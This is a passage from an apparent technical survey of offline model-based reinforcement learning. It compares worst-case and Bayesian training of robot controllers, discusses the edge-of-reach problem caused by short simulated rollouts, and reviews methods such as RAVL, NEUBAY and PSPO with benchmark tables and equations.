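| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 | 167.6 |
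| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 | 68.3 |

The recordings from the walking robots didn't contain this noise, so the second column measures robustness to a changed system. Without the noise, covariate shift is the main difficulty, and ROMBRL scored slightly below MOBILE. ROMI's average on the same nine datasets is 95.7, also no better than MOBILE's. The older methods' noise-free scores come from a public code repository, so some of their drop under noise may be due to different training runs. The "real" tokamak was an ensemble of networks fitted to DIII-D data, which another network can probably match more easily than it could match the actual machine.

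### When the worst case is unlikely

The main objection to worst-case training is that it gives an improbable simulator as much influence as a probable one. Suppose the blocked simulator has a 1% chance of being right and the best fit 99%. The short cut then averages 8.92 and the corridor 6, but worst-case training still selects the corridor. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) argues that conservatism of this kind lowers average performance and discourages actions that are rare in the data but may be very good.

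They illustrate this with 100 rounds of choosing between two arms of a gambling machine. The known arm pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the record has no data on the other. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the controller always uses the known arm. Max-min training would do the same, since the unknown arm might pay nothing. If the unknown arm pays 1 with probability 0.9, the controller gives up 40 units on average over the 100 rounds. A controller trained on the average over plausible simulators could try the unknown arm and keep whichever proved better, losing little if the unknown arm is worse.

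A large enough loss from failure can reverse the comparison. If the robot loses 300 units by getting stuck in the doorway, a 1% chance of getting stuck makes the corridor better on average too. An engineer who trusts the 1% can therefore include that loss in the reward and use the average. But all the recorded runs used the corridor, so the 1% is an assumption. If the true chance is 5%, a loss of about 51 units is enough to make the corridor better on average.

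The argument for training against the worst plausible simulator is strongest for systems whose failures would be severe and whose failure probability nobody can defend an estimate of. Ni and colleagues accept that conservatism reduces unsafe extrapolation. Operators also tend to run such systems cautiously, so the recorded data probably cover at least one acceptable controller, and Uehara and Sun's guarantee requires no more coverage than that.

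## Short simulated runs as a separate source of failure

MOPO and several of its successors train the controller on simulated runs of only a few steps, although the walking-robot tasks in D4RL last up to 1,000. Short runs give the simulator's errors little time to grow, but they can ruin the controller even if the simulator is perfect.

### Why engineers cut rollouts short

The practice of using short rollouts comes from MBPO, which Janner, Fu and colleagues introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). They designed it for training with continued access to the real system. Many earlier methods started every rollout where the task starts, so a controller could practise the later stages only in long rollouts, and compounding error made those unreliable. MBPO starts each rollout from a recorded state and runs it for $k$ steps. Recorded states come from all stages of the task, so many short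 rollouts can replace a few long ones.

Janner and colleagues derived a bound on how far the real return can fall below the return estimated from these branched rollouts. It simplifies to

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

where $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how much the new controller's actions differ from those of the controller that collected the data, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the simulator's one-step error under the new controller. Longer rollouts shrink the first term because the new controller determines more of the run, but each extra step adds simulator error to the second. An extra step lowers the bound as long as $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi$ is larger than $\varepsilon_m$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the best length is 69 steps if $\varepsilon_m$ is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if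 it is above 0.1. A more cautious version of the bound, which makes no assumption that the simulator generalises to the new controller, always recommends zero steps.

On the robot Hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still accurate enough to learn from, but the controller did worse than with shorter ones. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for learning.

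To illustrate compounding error, Janner and colleagues replayed a fixed list of 450 actions in the simulator, and the predicted hopping gradually degraded. Unlike a fixed list, a controller can correct drift because it reacts to the simulated state. *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024) reports that errors need not grow exponentially in that case, and that long rollouts then gave better value estimates than methods without a simulator. The case for very short rollouts is therefore weaker than the replay suggests, but offline methods adopted them from MBPO along with the rest of its procedure.

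### States whose values the critic never learns

For each transition $(s, a, r, s')$, the critic updates its value at $s$ towards a target that includes its value at $s'$. In a rollout $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_k$, the critic therefore updates its value at every state except the last, whose value is used only in a target. This does no harm if other rollouts pass through the same state at an earlier step, but some states can only be reached at the last step.

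Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call these states edge-of-reach. Let $\rho_{t,\pi}(s)$ be the probability that a rollout of controller $\pi$ is in state $s$ after $t$ steps. The state is edge-of-reach if

$$\rho_{k,\pi}(s) > 0 \text{ for some } \pi, \qquad \rho_{t,\pi}(s) = 0 \text{ for all } \pi \text{ and all } t < k.$$

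If transitions are random, a small threshold replaces the zero. In a continuous state space, the exact same state rarely occurs twice, so in practice it matters whether the critic has trained on similar states.

Short rollouts cause covariate shift in the critic's inputs rather than the simulator's. Offline methods without a simulator have the same problem with actions, because their targets use the new controller's actions while the recorded actions came from the behaviour policy. A simulator largely solves that problem, since the current controller picks the actions in the rollouts, but cutting the rollouts short recreates it for states.

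Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, form a chain, and all rollouts start in A and last three steps. In A, B and C, the controller can either stay and earn 1 or move to the next state and earn nothing. Once it reaches D, it stays there and earns nothing. The simulator reproduces these transitions and rewards exactly. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in A forever is worth 10 and being in D is worth 0.

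A rollout can reach D only on its third and last step, so the critic never updates its value for D. Suppose the network starts with a value of 20 for D. Moving from C to D then seems to be worth $0 + 0.9 \times 20 = 18$, which is more than the 10 for staying. Moving from B to C seems to be worth 16.2, and from A to B 14.58. The controller therefore walks to D and earns nothing. More rollouts don't help, because none contains a step that starts in D.

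If D had started at −20, the controller would have stayed where it was and earned its 10. Overestimates and underestimates are equally likely at first, but the controller favors the overestimates.

Sims and colleagues proved that an error of $\epsilon$ at the last state of a $k$-step rollout contributes $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ to the value estimate at step $t$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and five-step rollouts, 95% of the error reaches the value estimate at the first state.

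In the chain, the error can't exceed 20 because D's value stays fixed. With a neural network, the error can keep growing, since an update at C also changes the network's output at D. Ni and colleagues point to this drift as a way overestimates can spread. If the output at D were always 1.2 times the output at C, each update would multiply C's value by $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$, and a hundred updates would multiply it by about 2,200.

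Treating the last step of a rollout as the end of the task would remove the untrained target, but the controller would then ignore everything more than $k$ steps ahead.

### Replacing the learned simulator with the true dynamics

Sims and colleagues tested whether truncation alone can cause failure. The robots in D4RL are simulated, so they could generate rollouts with the exact dynamics instead of a learned simulator. They kept the rest of the procedure, including short rollouts from recorded states. An exact simulator has no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE become zero and the three methods reduce to the same unpenalised procedure. If simulator error were the only problem, scores should have risen.

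The table gives the scores, averaged over six training runs. RAVL is the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Robot and record | MOBILE, learned simulator | No penalty, true dynamics | RAVL, learned simulator | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mediocre controller | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, training history | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
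| Hopper, mediocre controller | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, training history | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, mediocre and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, mediocre controller | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, training history | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, mediocre and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

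The score fell by 84% to 95% on five of the nine datasets and by 22% and 31% on two others. It barely changed on the remaining two, both from HalfCheetah. RAVL's rollouts lasted five steps on HalfCheetah but one step on these Hopper and Walker2d datasets. If the unpenalised runs used the same rollout lengths, that may explain part of the difference between the robots.

The failure can also occur in an imperfect simulator. Using Walker2d data that included expert behavior, Sims and colleagues mixed the learned simulator's predictions with the true next states and rewards in varying proportions. MOPO failed as the mixture approached the true values, even though they tuned its penalty coefficient. Improving a simulator without changing anything else could therefore produce a worse controller.

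Sims and colleagues conclude that all methods with uncertainty penalties would fail in this way, which is a broader claim than their experiment supports. MOReL's penalty does vanish, but its rollouts can last up to 500 steps, according to Ni and colleagues, so truncation should matter much less. COMBO's adjustment wouldn't vanish, because it depends on how common a state-action pair is and not on the simulator's uncertainty.

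### Rewards too small to explain the values

With a learned simulator and no penalty, the critic's values on the same Walker2d data grew beyond $10^{10}$. Model exploitation is the usual explanation, but at a discount of 0.99 it would have to produce an average reward of $10^{10} \times (1 - 0.99) = 10^8$ per step to account for a value of $10^{10}$.

The controllers' rewards in the simulator were far below that, averaging 4.89 per step on HalfCheetah, 2.37 on Hopper and 3.96 on Walker2d, compared with true rewards of 5.01, 2.44 and 3.96. If rewards never exceed 10, the value can't exceed 1,000 however wrong the predicted states are, so the explosion must come from the critic. Engineers can make the same check offline by comparing the critic's values with the largest possible reward divided by $1-\gamma$.

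The comparison doesn't completely rule out the simulator as a cause. A wrong prediction can put the controller in a state that the critic has never trained on, and the explosion can start there even though the reward looks normal.

### Correcting only the edge-of-reach states

Sims and colleagues isolated the cause in a simpler experiment, where each action moved a point across a plane by a chosen amount and the rollouts used the exact dynamics. The task lasted 30 steps, but rollouts lasted only 10 and started inside a small square, so the point could reach some outer positions only on the last step of a rollout.

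The controller improved for about 25 epochs (rounds of training). It then began to aim for states and actions it had never tried, and after about 160 epochs it reached the edge-of-reach states. The critic's values grew without limit, and the final controller headed for an arbitrary point at the edge regardless of the reward.

Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced the critic's values at edge-of-reach states with the correct ones. This affected only 0.4% of the states during training, yet the controller learned the task. Since they changed nothing else, the wrong values at these states must have caused the failure. This correction can't be used in practice because it requires the true values, which the critic is supposed to learn.

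### Reach-Aware Value Learning

RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) estimates where the critic lacks training. It trains $N$ critics and uses the lowest of their values in the target:

$$y = r + \gamma\min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q_i(s',a').$$

Critics tend to give similar estimates at states where they have trained and different ones elsewhere, so taking the minimum mainly lowers values at edge-of-reach states. If five critics in the chain estimate D's value as 20, 12, 4, 1 and −6, the target for moving there from C is $0.9 \times (-6) = -5.4$, and the controller stays at C. RAVL uses ten critics on eleven of the twelve D4RL datasets and 30 on the other, with an extra loss term that keeps them from becoming too similar. In the experiment on the plane, the critics' estimates differed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL did about as well as the correction with true values.

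On D4RL with the true dynamics, RAVL avoided the collapse on every dataset. With learned simulators and no uncertainty penalty, it averaged 77.3 over all twelve datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE. RAVL takes its critics from EDAC, which uses no simulator and averaged 76.0. The simulator therefore added little on average, though RAVL was about 13 points ahead of EDAC on two of the HalfCheetah datasets. Without a simulator, taking the minimum over the critics lowers the value of unfamiliar actions, which keeps the controller close to the recorded data. In RAVL, the minimum mainly affects unfamiliar states, so the controller has more freedom to choose new actions.

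Sims and colleagues also tried RAVL on tasks where the controller sees only camera images. RAVL averaged 37.6, against 35.5 for the method it extends, a small gap given how much the scores varied between runs. They kept an uncertainty penalty for these tasks because it improved the results.

### Did earlier penalties work for this reason?

Sims and colleagues claim that earlier penalties worked mainly because they happened to lower values near edge-of-reach states, which tend to lie far from the data, where uncertainty is also high. RAVL's scores with learned simulators are good evidence for this, because they show that on these robots a method can nearly match MOBILE without penalizing simulator error. The claim would also explain why MOPO did well on the jumping task even though its penalty predicted the simulator's error poorly. It also fits the finding that MOPO's penalty made no difference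 on HalfCheetah's training-history data, one of the two datasets that barely changed under the true dynamics.

The direct evidence is weaker. Sims and colleagues compared MOPO's penalty with the disagreement among RAVL's critics and found correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. The highest accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Lu and colleagues found a stronger correlation between their best uncertainty measure and the simulator's true error, and MOPO's measure did only slightly worse than the best. The two comparisons use different data and statistics, but they don't suggest that penalties follow the critic's problem more closely than the simulator's errors.

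RAVL's success doesn't fully separate the two causes either. If a simulator error leads to an unrealistic state, the critics' estimates will probably differ there too, and taking the minimum will lower the state's value. So RAVL may protect against some simulator errors, just as a penalty for simulator error may protect against untrained values.

The true-dynamics experiment shows that truncation alone can ruin training. It doesn't measure how much damage simulator errors do, because it removes them. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that simulators for the main benchmarks are very accurate, so the edge-of-reach problem dominates there, and that the two problems may occur together elsewhere. Their explanation of the penalties is plausible for D4RL's walking robots but untested for a machine with little recorded data and a poor simulator.

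### Tests since 2024

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, ran a similar experiment with MBPO, which keeps collecting real data. They used one-step rollouts on 15 simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. On six tasks, MBPO never did better than a random controller, although the same learning algorithm did without simulated data. They then gave MBPO the exact dynamics on six tasks, including some where it had failed. On four of these six tasks, MBPO still didn't consistently learn faster than the version without simulated data, though it did now learn on the ones it had failed before.

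Simulator error clearly did harm here, but so did something else, which may not have been the edge-of-reach problem. The critic mostly underestimated values instead of overestimating them. On two tasks, periodically resetting the actor and critic networks solved the problem, which suggests the networks had lost their ability to learn. Continued data collection should also make edge-of-reach states rarer, because states the controller reaches in reality become starting points for later rollouts.

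Ni and colleagues tested truncation more directly, in an offline setting. They trained controllers in learned simulators without a penalty and ended a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement passed a threshold. The loosest threshold was the largest disagreement on any recorded state-action pair, and the stricter ones were lower percentiles of the same disagreements.

| Threshold, as a percentile of recorded disagreement | D4RL average, 12 datasets | NeoRL average, 9 datasets |
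|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 99.9 | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| 99 | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| 90 | 22.5 | 16.7 |

When Ni and colleagues tightened the threshold, scores collapsed and the critic's values rose far above what the controllers achieved. This happened even though a stricter threshold keeps only the steps on which the simulators agree best, which should reduce simulator error. The other settings had been tuned for the loosest threshold, which exaggerates the drop but is unlikely to account for all of it. The result shows that short rollouts can do severe damage with learned simulators too. It also suggests that longer rollouts could help, as discussed in the next section.

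The same work also contains evidence that simulator error matters. With the loosest threshold, rollouts often lasted hundreds of steps, so untrained values at the end had little weight. On Hopper data collected by a mediocre controller, an uncertainty penalty still raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Across the D4RL datasets, though, small penalties left the average score almost unchanged, and the largest lowered it to 57.4. Ni and colleagues also discuss ADM-v2, a 2026 method that avoids truncation by running rollouts for the whole task. Long rollouts help ADM-v2 most when the penalty is strong, and very long ones can make it worse when the penalty is light.

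*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes rollout length as a tradeoff between these two errors, because short rollouts accumulate bias through repeated bootstrapping and long ones accumulate simulator error. An engineer who changes the rollout length therefore has to reconsider the penalty too, as Lu and colleagues did when they searched over settings.

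## Averaging over plausible simulators

Worst-case training can let a simulator that is almost certainly wrong decide what the controller does. The Bayesian alternative weights each simulator by its probability of being right and looks for the controller with the highest average return:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat T\sim P(\hat T\mid D)}\left[J_{\hat T}(\pi)\right], \qquad P(\hat T\mid D)\propto P(\hat T)\,P(D\mid\hat T).$$

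The prior $P(\hat T)$ is the probability that the engineer assigns to a simulator before seeing any data, and $P(D\mid\hat T)$ is the probability of the recorded transitions under that simulator. Their product, rescaled to sum to 1 over all the simulators, is the posterior $P(\hat T\mid D)$. Two simulators that differ only at a doorway missing from the recorded data give that data the same probability, so their relative posterior probabilities come entirely from the prior.

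### Why the controller needs a memory

*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) showed that this objective makes the problem partially observable, even if the controller can see the machine's whole state. Maximising the average is equivalent to playing a game in which each run uses a single simulator, drawn from the posterior at the start and hidden from the controller. The full state of this game is the pair $(s,\hat T)$, but the controller sees only $s$.

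The history of a run is evidence about $\hat T$, so a controller that remembers it can do better. One example in the paper is a driver whose data come mostly from main roads, with a few trips through side streets. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes, and a side street takes 20 minutes in one simulator and 90 in another, equally probable one where it is congested. Always taking the side street averages 55 minutes, so a controller that must commit to one route takes the main road. A controller with a memory can try the side street and turn back if it has made little progress after two minutes. Its trips take 20 or 34 minutes, an average of 27.

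Each observed transition changes the probability $b(\hat T)$ of each simulator by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\hat T)\propto b(\hat T)\,\hat T(s',r\mid s,a).$$

Ghosh and colleagues proved that the best controller needs only the current state and these probabilities, and that a controller without memory can be far worse. In their example, the controller starts in the middle of a corridor with an exit at one end, $n$ steps away, and doesn't know which end. A controller with memory can walk to one end and, if the exit isn't there, to the other, which takes $2n$ steps on average. A controller without memory must choose its direction from its position alone, and takes at least about $n^2/2$ steps on average. For $n = 100$, the averages are 200 steps with memory and at least about 5,000 without.

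### An arm that nobody tried

A two-armed gambling machine studied by Ni and colleagues shows when this flexibility helps. They fitted an ensemble of networks to 1,000 recorded plays of one arm, the known arm. The networks all predicted that it pays about half the time, but their predictions for the unknown arm varied about ten times as much, with some above 0.5 and some below. A large uncertainty penalty keeps the controller on the known arm.

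A controller with a memory can use past payouts to choose between the arms. For example, it can play the unknown arm ten times, keep it if it paid at least six times, and otherwise return to the known arm. The table gives the expected totals over 100 rounds for the five payout probabilities that Ni and colleagues used in their test.

| Unknown arm's chance of paying | Always the known arm | Ten trials, then choose |
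|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 45.1 |
| 0.30 | 50 | 47.1 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 52.8 |
| 0.70 | 50 | 67.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99.0 |

The rule never loses more than 5 units on average and can gain almost 50. If every payout probability is equally likely beforehand, the rule averages 60.2. A controller without memory averages 50 whichever arm it plays, so the entire gain comes from reacting to the results. Ni and colleagues found the same pattern. Their trained controller did slightly worse than the penalised one when the unknown arm was worse, and clearly better when that arm was better. They conclude that the Bayesian approach suits data from poor controllers, where good actions are rare or missing.

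The result depends on the prior. The recorded plays contain no information about the unknown arm, so the networks' predictions for it reflect their random starting weights and how they extrapolate. If every network had predicted a payout below 0.5, the controller would have had no reason to try the arm. Ghosh and colleagues are more cautious about such cases and expect no improvement over the main road if the data contain no side-street trips.

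The guarantee is also weaker in one respect than Uehara and Sun's for worst-case training, which requires the data to cover only the situations that one good controller reaches. Ni and colleagues' bound for the Bayesian controller also depends on how well the data cover the situations that this controller reaches, averaged over the posterior. They call this the "price of Bayesianism".

### How NEUBAY works

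NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", is Ni and colleagues' algorithm for larger tasks. It trains 128 networks on the same data from different random starting weights and keeps the 100 with the lowest error on held-out transitions. It uses these 100 simulators, counted equally, in place of the posterior.

Each rollout starts at a random moment in a recorded run, and the controller receives the history up to that moment. NEUBAY then picks one of the 100 simulators and uses it for the whole rollout. MBPO and many of its successors pick a new one at every step, which would leave the controller with no fixed simulator to identify. The rollout stops when the task ends or when the simulators disagree more than they do on any recorded state-action pair. If disagreement ends the rollout, the critic still estimates the reward that would have followed.

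Long rollouts can drive the predicted states to absurd values. NEUBAY limits this with layer normalisation, which rescales the features inside each network to a fixed overall size. If the last hidden layer has $k$ features and the output weights are $W$, the predicted change in one step is at most $\sqrt{k}\,\|W\|$. After $H$ steps, the simulated state is at most $H\sqrt{k}\,\|W\|$ from its starting point, so that distance can't grow exponentially. In a test on HalfCheetah, predicted states diverged within about ten steps without normalisation and stayed bounded with it. Normalisation limits only the size of the predictions, which can still be wrong.

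The actor and the critic each have a recurrent network that condenses the history into a running summary. Small changes to a recurrent network's weights can drastically alter its summary of a long history, so these networks learn much more slowly than the rest. After deployment, the weights stay fixed and only the summary changes.

### What long rollouts gain and what they cost

NEUBAY has no penalty to keep the critic's values down, and relies on long rollouts instead. Over a rollout of $H$ steps, the Bellman updates lead the critic towards this target for the first state-action pair:

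$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_j + \gamma^H\,Q(\hat h_H,\hat a_H),$$

where $\hat r_j$ is the simulated reward at step $j$, and $\hat h_H$ and $\hat a_H$ are the history and action at the end. Overestimation comes mainly from the last term, since the final state may be an edge-of-reach state, on which the critic never trains. Suppose the critic overestimates it by 100 and the discount factor is 0.99. The error in the target is then 95 with a rollout of 5 steps, 53 with 64 steps, 7.6 with 256 and 0.6 with 512.

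However, a longer rollout also puts more simulated rewards into the target, and these become less reliable as errors compound. If the critic's error at the end of the rollout is $\epsilon$ and the next simulated reward is off by $e$, one more step changes the combined error from $\gamma^H\epsilon$ to at most $\gamma^H e + \gamma^{H+1}\epsilon$. The extra step helps if $e < (1-\gamma)\epsilon$, which in the example means a reward error below 1. An engineer doesn't know $e$ or $\epsilon$, so NEUBAY uses the simulators' disagreement as a rough guide to where the rewards become unreliable.

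Long rollouts do nothing to stop model exploitation. Averaging over simulators gives some protection, because an exploit that works in only one of 100 simulators adds a hundredth of its gain to the average. But a controller with memory might learn to recognise which simulator it is in and use a different exploit in each. Ni and colleagues didn't test for this.

### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with published methods on four groups of datasets. These cover the walking and running robots of D4RL and NeoRL, a simulated robot hand that handles objects, and a four-legged robot that earns a reward only when it reaches its goal in a maze. The strongest competing methods in the table are all conservative and use a simulator.

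| Group | Datasets | NEUBAY | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL, walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| Maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY has a lower average in every group, but it set new best scores on seven of the 33 datasets. Three of these gains were statistically significant. One of the largest gains was on a robot-hand task with a pen, where the best score rose from 74.1 to 91.3. On Walker2d data from a mediocre controller, it rose from 95.5 to 106.4, though with a standard deviation of 23 across training runs.

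NEUBAY's results vary more with the type of record than the averages show. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour and on 5 of the 7 with better behaviour and moderately broad coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with better behaviour and narrow coverage. Conservative methods are therefore still the better choice for a narrow record of competent behaviour, which is what a cautious operator is likely to have. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset using scores from the real environment, as is common in this field.

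In 21 of the 23 tasks that last up to 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task, and the maximum was between 256 and 1,000. Stopping rollouts earlier made the scores collapse, as the previous section described.

Memory made much less difference on the walking robots. Without it, the average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL but rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. These results are better evidence for long rollouts than for adaptation. On the four maze datasets where NEUBAY scored above zero, removing the memory cut the average from 43.2 to 1.3. However, the goal's exact position varies and the controller can't see it, so the memory may help it find the goal rather than identify the simulator.

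Ghosh and colleagues had also found only small gains on D4RL with APE-V, which applies the Bayesian idea to an ensemble of critics instead of simulators. They suggest that these datasets rarely leave several clearly different possibilities to choose between. APE-V helped more in a task designed to leave several, where a picture indicates which of four doors is unlocked. A fixed controller that misreads the picture keeps pushing the same locked door, whereas APE-V's controller tried another and often got out even when only one of its five critics had read the picture correctly.

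### An ensemble is a rough posterior

Ghosh and colleagues used critics because they believed an accurate posterior over simulators is unobtainable in most applications. NEUBAY's results support the concern about small ensembles. Its average D4RL score fell from 80.1 with 100 simulators to 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with five.

Small ensembles miss rare possibilities. Suppose the true posterior gives a 1% chance that a doorway is blocked, and each simulator is an independent draw from that posterior. Five simulators will all predict a clear doorway 95% of the time, and 100 simulators will 37% of the time. If one of the five predicts a blockage, the controller trains as if the chance were 20%.

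Real ensembles are probably worse, because their members aren't independent draws and can make the same mistake. Random starting weights also define a prior that no engineer chose, and whether 100 networks make different predictions about a doorway may have little to do with how often doorways are blocked.

### Posterior sampling with a memoryless controller

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, also do without an uncertainty penalty, but their controller has no memory. Their algorithm, PSPO, trains ten simulators and keeps adjusting their weights while the controller learns:

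$$P(\hat T_i)\propto \exp(-\beta F_i).$$

Here $F_i$ is the average squared difference between the critic's values and the targets that simulator $i$ produces for the same state-action pairs, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this difference affects the simulator's weight. With $\beta = 1$, a simulator with $F = 1$ gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with $F = 3$.

The weights depend on agreement with the critic instead of the probability of the recorded transitions, so they don't form a posterior in the usual sense. If the critic overvalues a state, a simulator that is consistent with that error can gain weight while an accurate one loses it.

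PSPO also draws a new simulator at every step. This is equivalent to training in a single simulator whose transition probabilities are the weighted average of the ten. The controller then has no hidden simulator to identify, so a memory would be useless. In the driving example, the side street would switch between clear and congested at random during the trip. PSPO therefore averages over simulators but loses the adaptation that made averaging attractive in the two-armed example.

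PSPO scored best on 13 of 18 D4RL datasets and averaged 91.2 across all 18, compared with 88.2 for PMDB, the next-best method. Weighting the ten simulators equally lowered the score on every dataset, by about 68% on three of the six Hopper datasets.

PSPO replaces the penalty with a term that pulls the controller towards the behaviour policy. Without this term, the score on Walker2d expert data fell by 79%. Lin and colleagues call the method pessimism-free, which is true of how it treats uncertainty, but the term still discourages actions that are rare in the recorded data.

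The weights often concentrate on very few simulators. Lin and colleagues calculated the effective number of simulators out of ten from the weights. At their recommended setting, it was between 1.3 and 2.0 on HalfCheetah and between 3.3 and 7.5 on Hopper, so PSPO does little averaging on HalfCheetah. Their proof that the weights, critic and controller converge jointly requires the simulators to be almost identical. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and both of the method's coefficients set to 1, the product of the largest critic inconsistency and the largest disagreement between simulators must stay below about 0.0001.

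### Adapting after deployment

Ni, Jain and colleagues (September 2026) extend the Bayesian argument in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that if a controller will keep learning in use, offline training should prepare it to learn rather than produce a finished controller. The posterior from the recorded data then becomes its prior after deployment. Such a controller needs a memory, and it must sometimes try uncertain actions and change course when they fail.

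They object to conservatism mainly because it can make later improvement harder. If offline training gives an unrecorded action almost no probability, the controller will rarely try it afterwards, even when the action is good and further training would reveal this. The controller can adapt by relying on its memory alone, by planning ahead with a simulator, or by updating its weights temporarily or permanently.

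This position paper acknowledges that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether a controller improves through use, and proposes scoring controllers over several successive episodes, including some in which the system has changed. It also accepts that some conservatism may still be necessary, and that conservatism fits the safety requirements of high-stakes applications.

Exploration carries little risk in the two-armed example because a failed trial loses half a unit on average and the controller can always go back. The driver can turn round too, but a robot stuck in a doorway can't, so remembering the mistake doesn't help it. Suppose that the first play of the unknown arm might break the machine and lose 300 units. The ten-trial rule gains about 10 units on average when nothing breaks, so it is a bad choice if the chance of breakage is above roughly 3%. As with the blocked doorway, that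 chance can't be estimated from the record, so the posterior estimate may be badly wrong. For safety-critical work, Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back the uncertainty penalty.

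## Collecting new data from the trained controller

A single real run through an unrecorded doorway can show whether it is blocked, which no method can determine from the recorded data alone. Access to a real system is usually limited, so the engineer has to decide which data to collect. An obvious choice is to run the trained controller, because it visits the states where the simulator's predictions affect its performance. Ross and Bagnell point out that control engineers often fit a model, test a controller, and then collect more data where the model needs improvement. Their iterative method turns this practice into an algorithm with a guarantee.

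### Ross and Bagnell's iterative method

The method adapts DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm for imitating an expert. The engineer first chooses an exploration distribution $\nu$ over state-action pairs, for example the pairs that an expert visits. Each round $n$ then has three steps:

1. Train a controller $\pi_n$ in the current simulator $\hat T_n$.
2. Collect transitions from the real system. Each one comes from $\nu$ with probability one half, and otherwise from running $\pi_n$.
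3. Add them to all the earlier data and refit the simulator.

To draw a transition from $\pi_n$, the engineer runs the controller, stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and keeps only the last transition. This samples exactly from the discounted visitation distribution, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ each kept transition takes about 100 real steps on average.

The new data in round $n$ therefore follow the distribution

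$$\rho_n = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac12\,d^{\pi_n}_T.$$

The bound for one-off fitting contained a coefficient $c^{\hat\pi}$ for how poorly the record covers the trained controller. To see why it disappears, let $e_n$ be the L1 error of $\hat T_n$ at a state-action pair, let $\pi'$ be any other controller, and let $c^{\pi'}$ be the largest density ratio between the real visits of $\pi'$ and $\nu$. With the same scale factor $H = \gamma R/(1-\gamma)^2$ as before,

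$$\begin{aligned}
J_T(\pi') - J_T(\pi_n) &\le \varepsilon_{\text{opt},n} + \tfrac{H}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_n}_T}[e_n] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi'}_T}[e_n]\right)\\
&\le \varepsilon_{\text{opt},n} + \tfrac{H}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_n}_T}[e_n] + c^{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[e_n]\right)\\
&\le \varepsilon_{\text{opt},n} + c^{\pi'} H\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_n}[e_n].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the training shortfall plus the simulation errors for the two controllers. The second line replaces the visits of $\pi'$ with the exploration distribution, which introduces the coefficient $c^{\pi'}$. The third uses $c^{\pi'} \geq 1$, which holds because the largest ratio between two distributions is always at least 1. The error for $\pi_n$ needs no coefficient because half of the new data come from $\pi_n$.

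One difficulty remains. The engineer fits $\hat T_n$ before collecting the data of round $n$, so a good fit to the past doesn't guarantee a small $\mathbb{E}_{\rho_n}[e_n]$. Ross and Bagnell therefore treat the repeated refitting as online learning, in which a learner commits to a model, sees new data and updates. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Averaging the inequality over $N$ rounds then gives their Theorem 4.1, written here for rewards:

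$$J_T(\pi') - J_T(\hat\pi) \le \bar\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + c^{\pi'} H\left(\bar\varepsilon_{\text{mdl}} + \bar\varepsilon_{\text{rgt}}\right).$$

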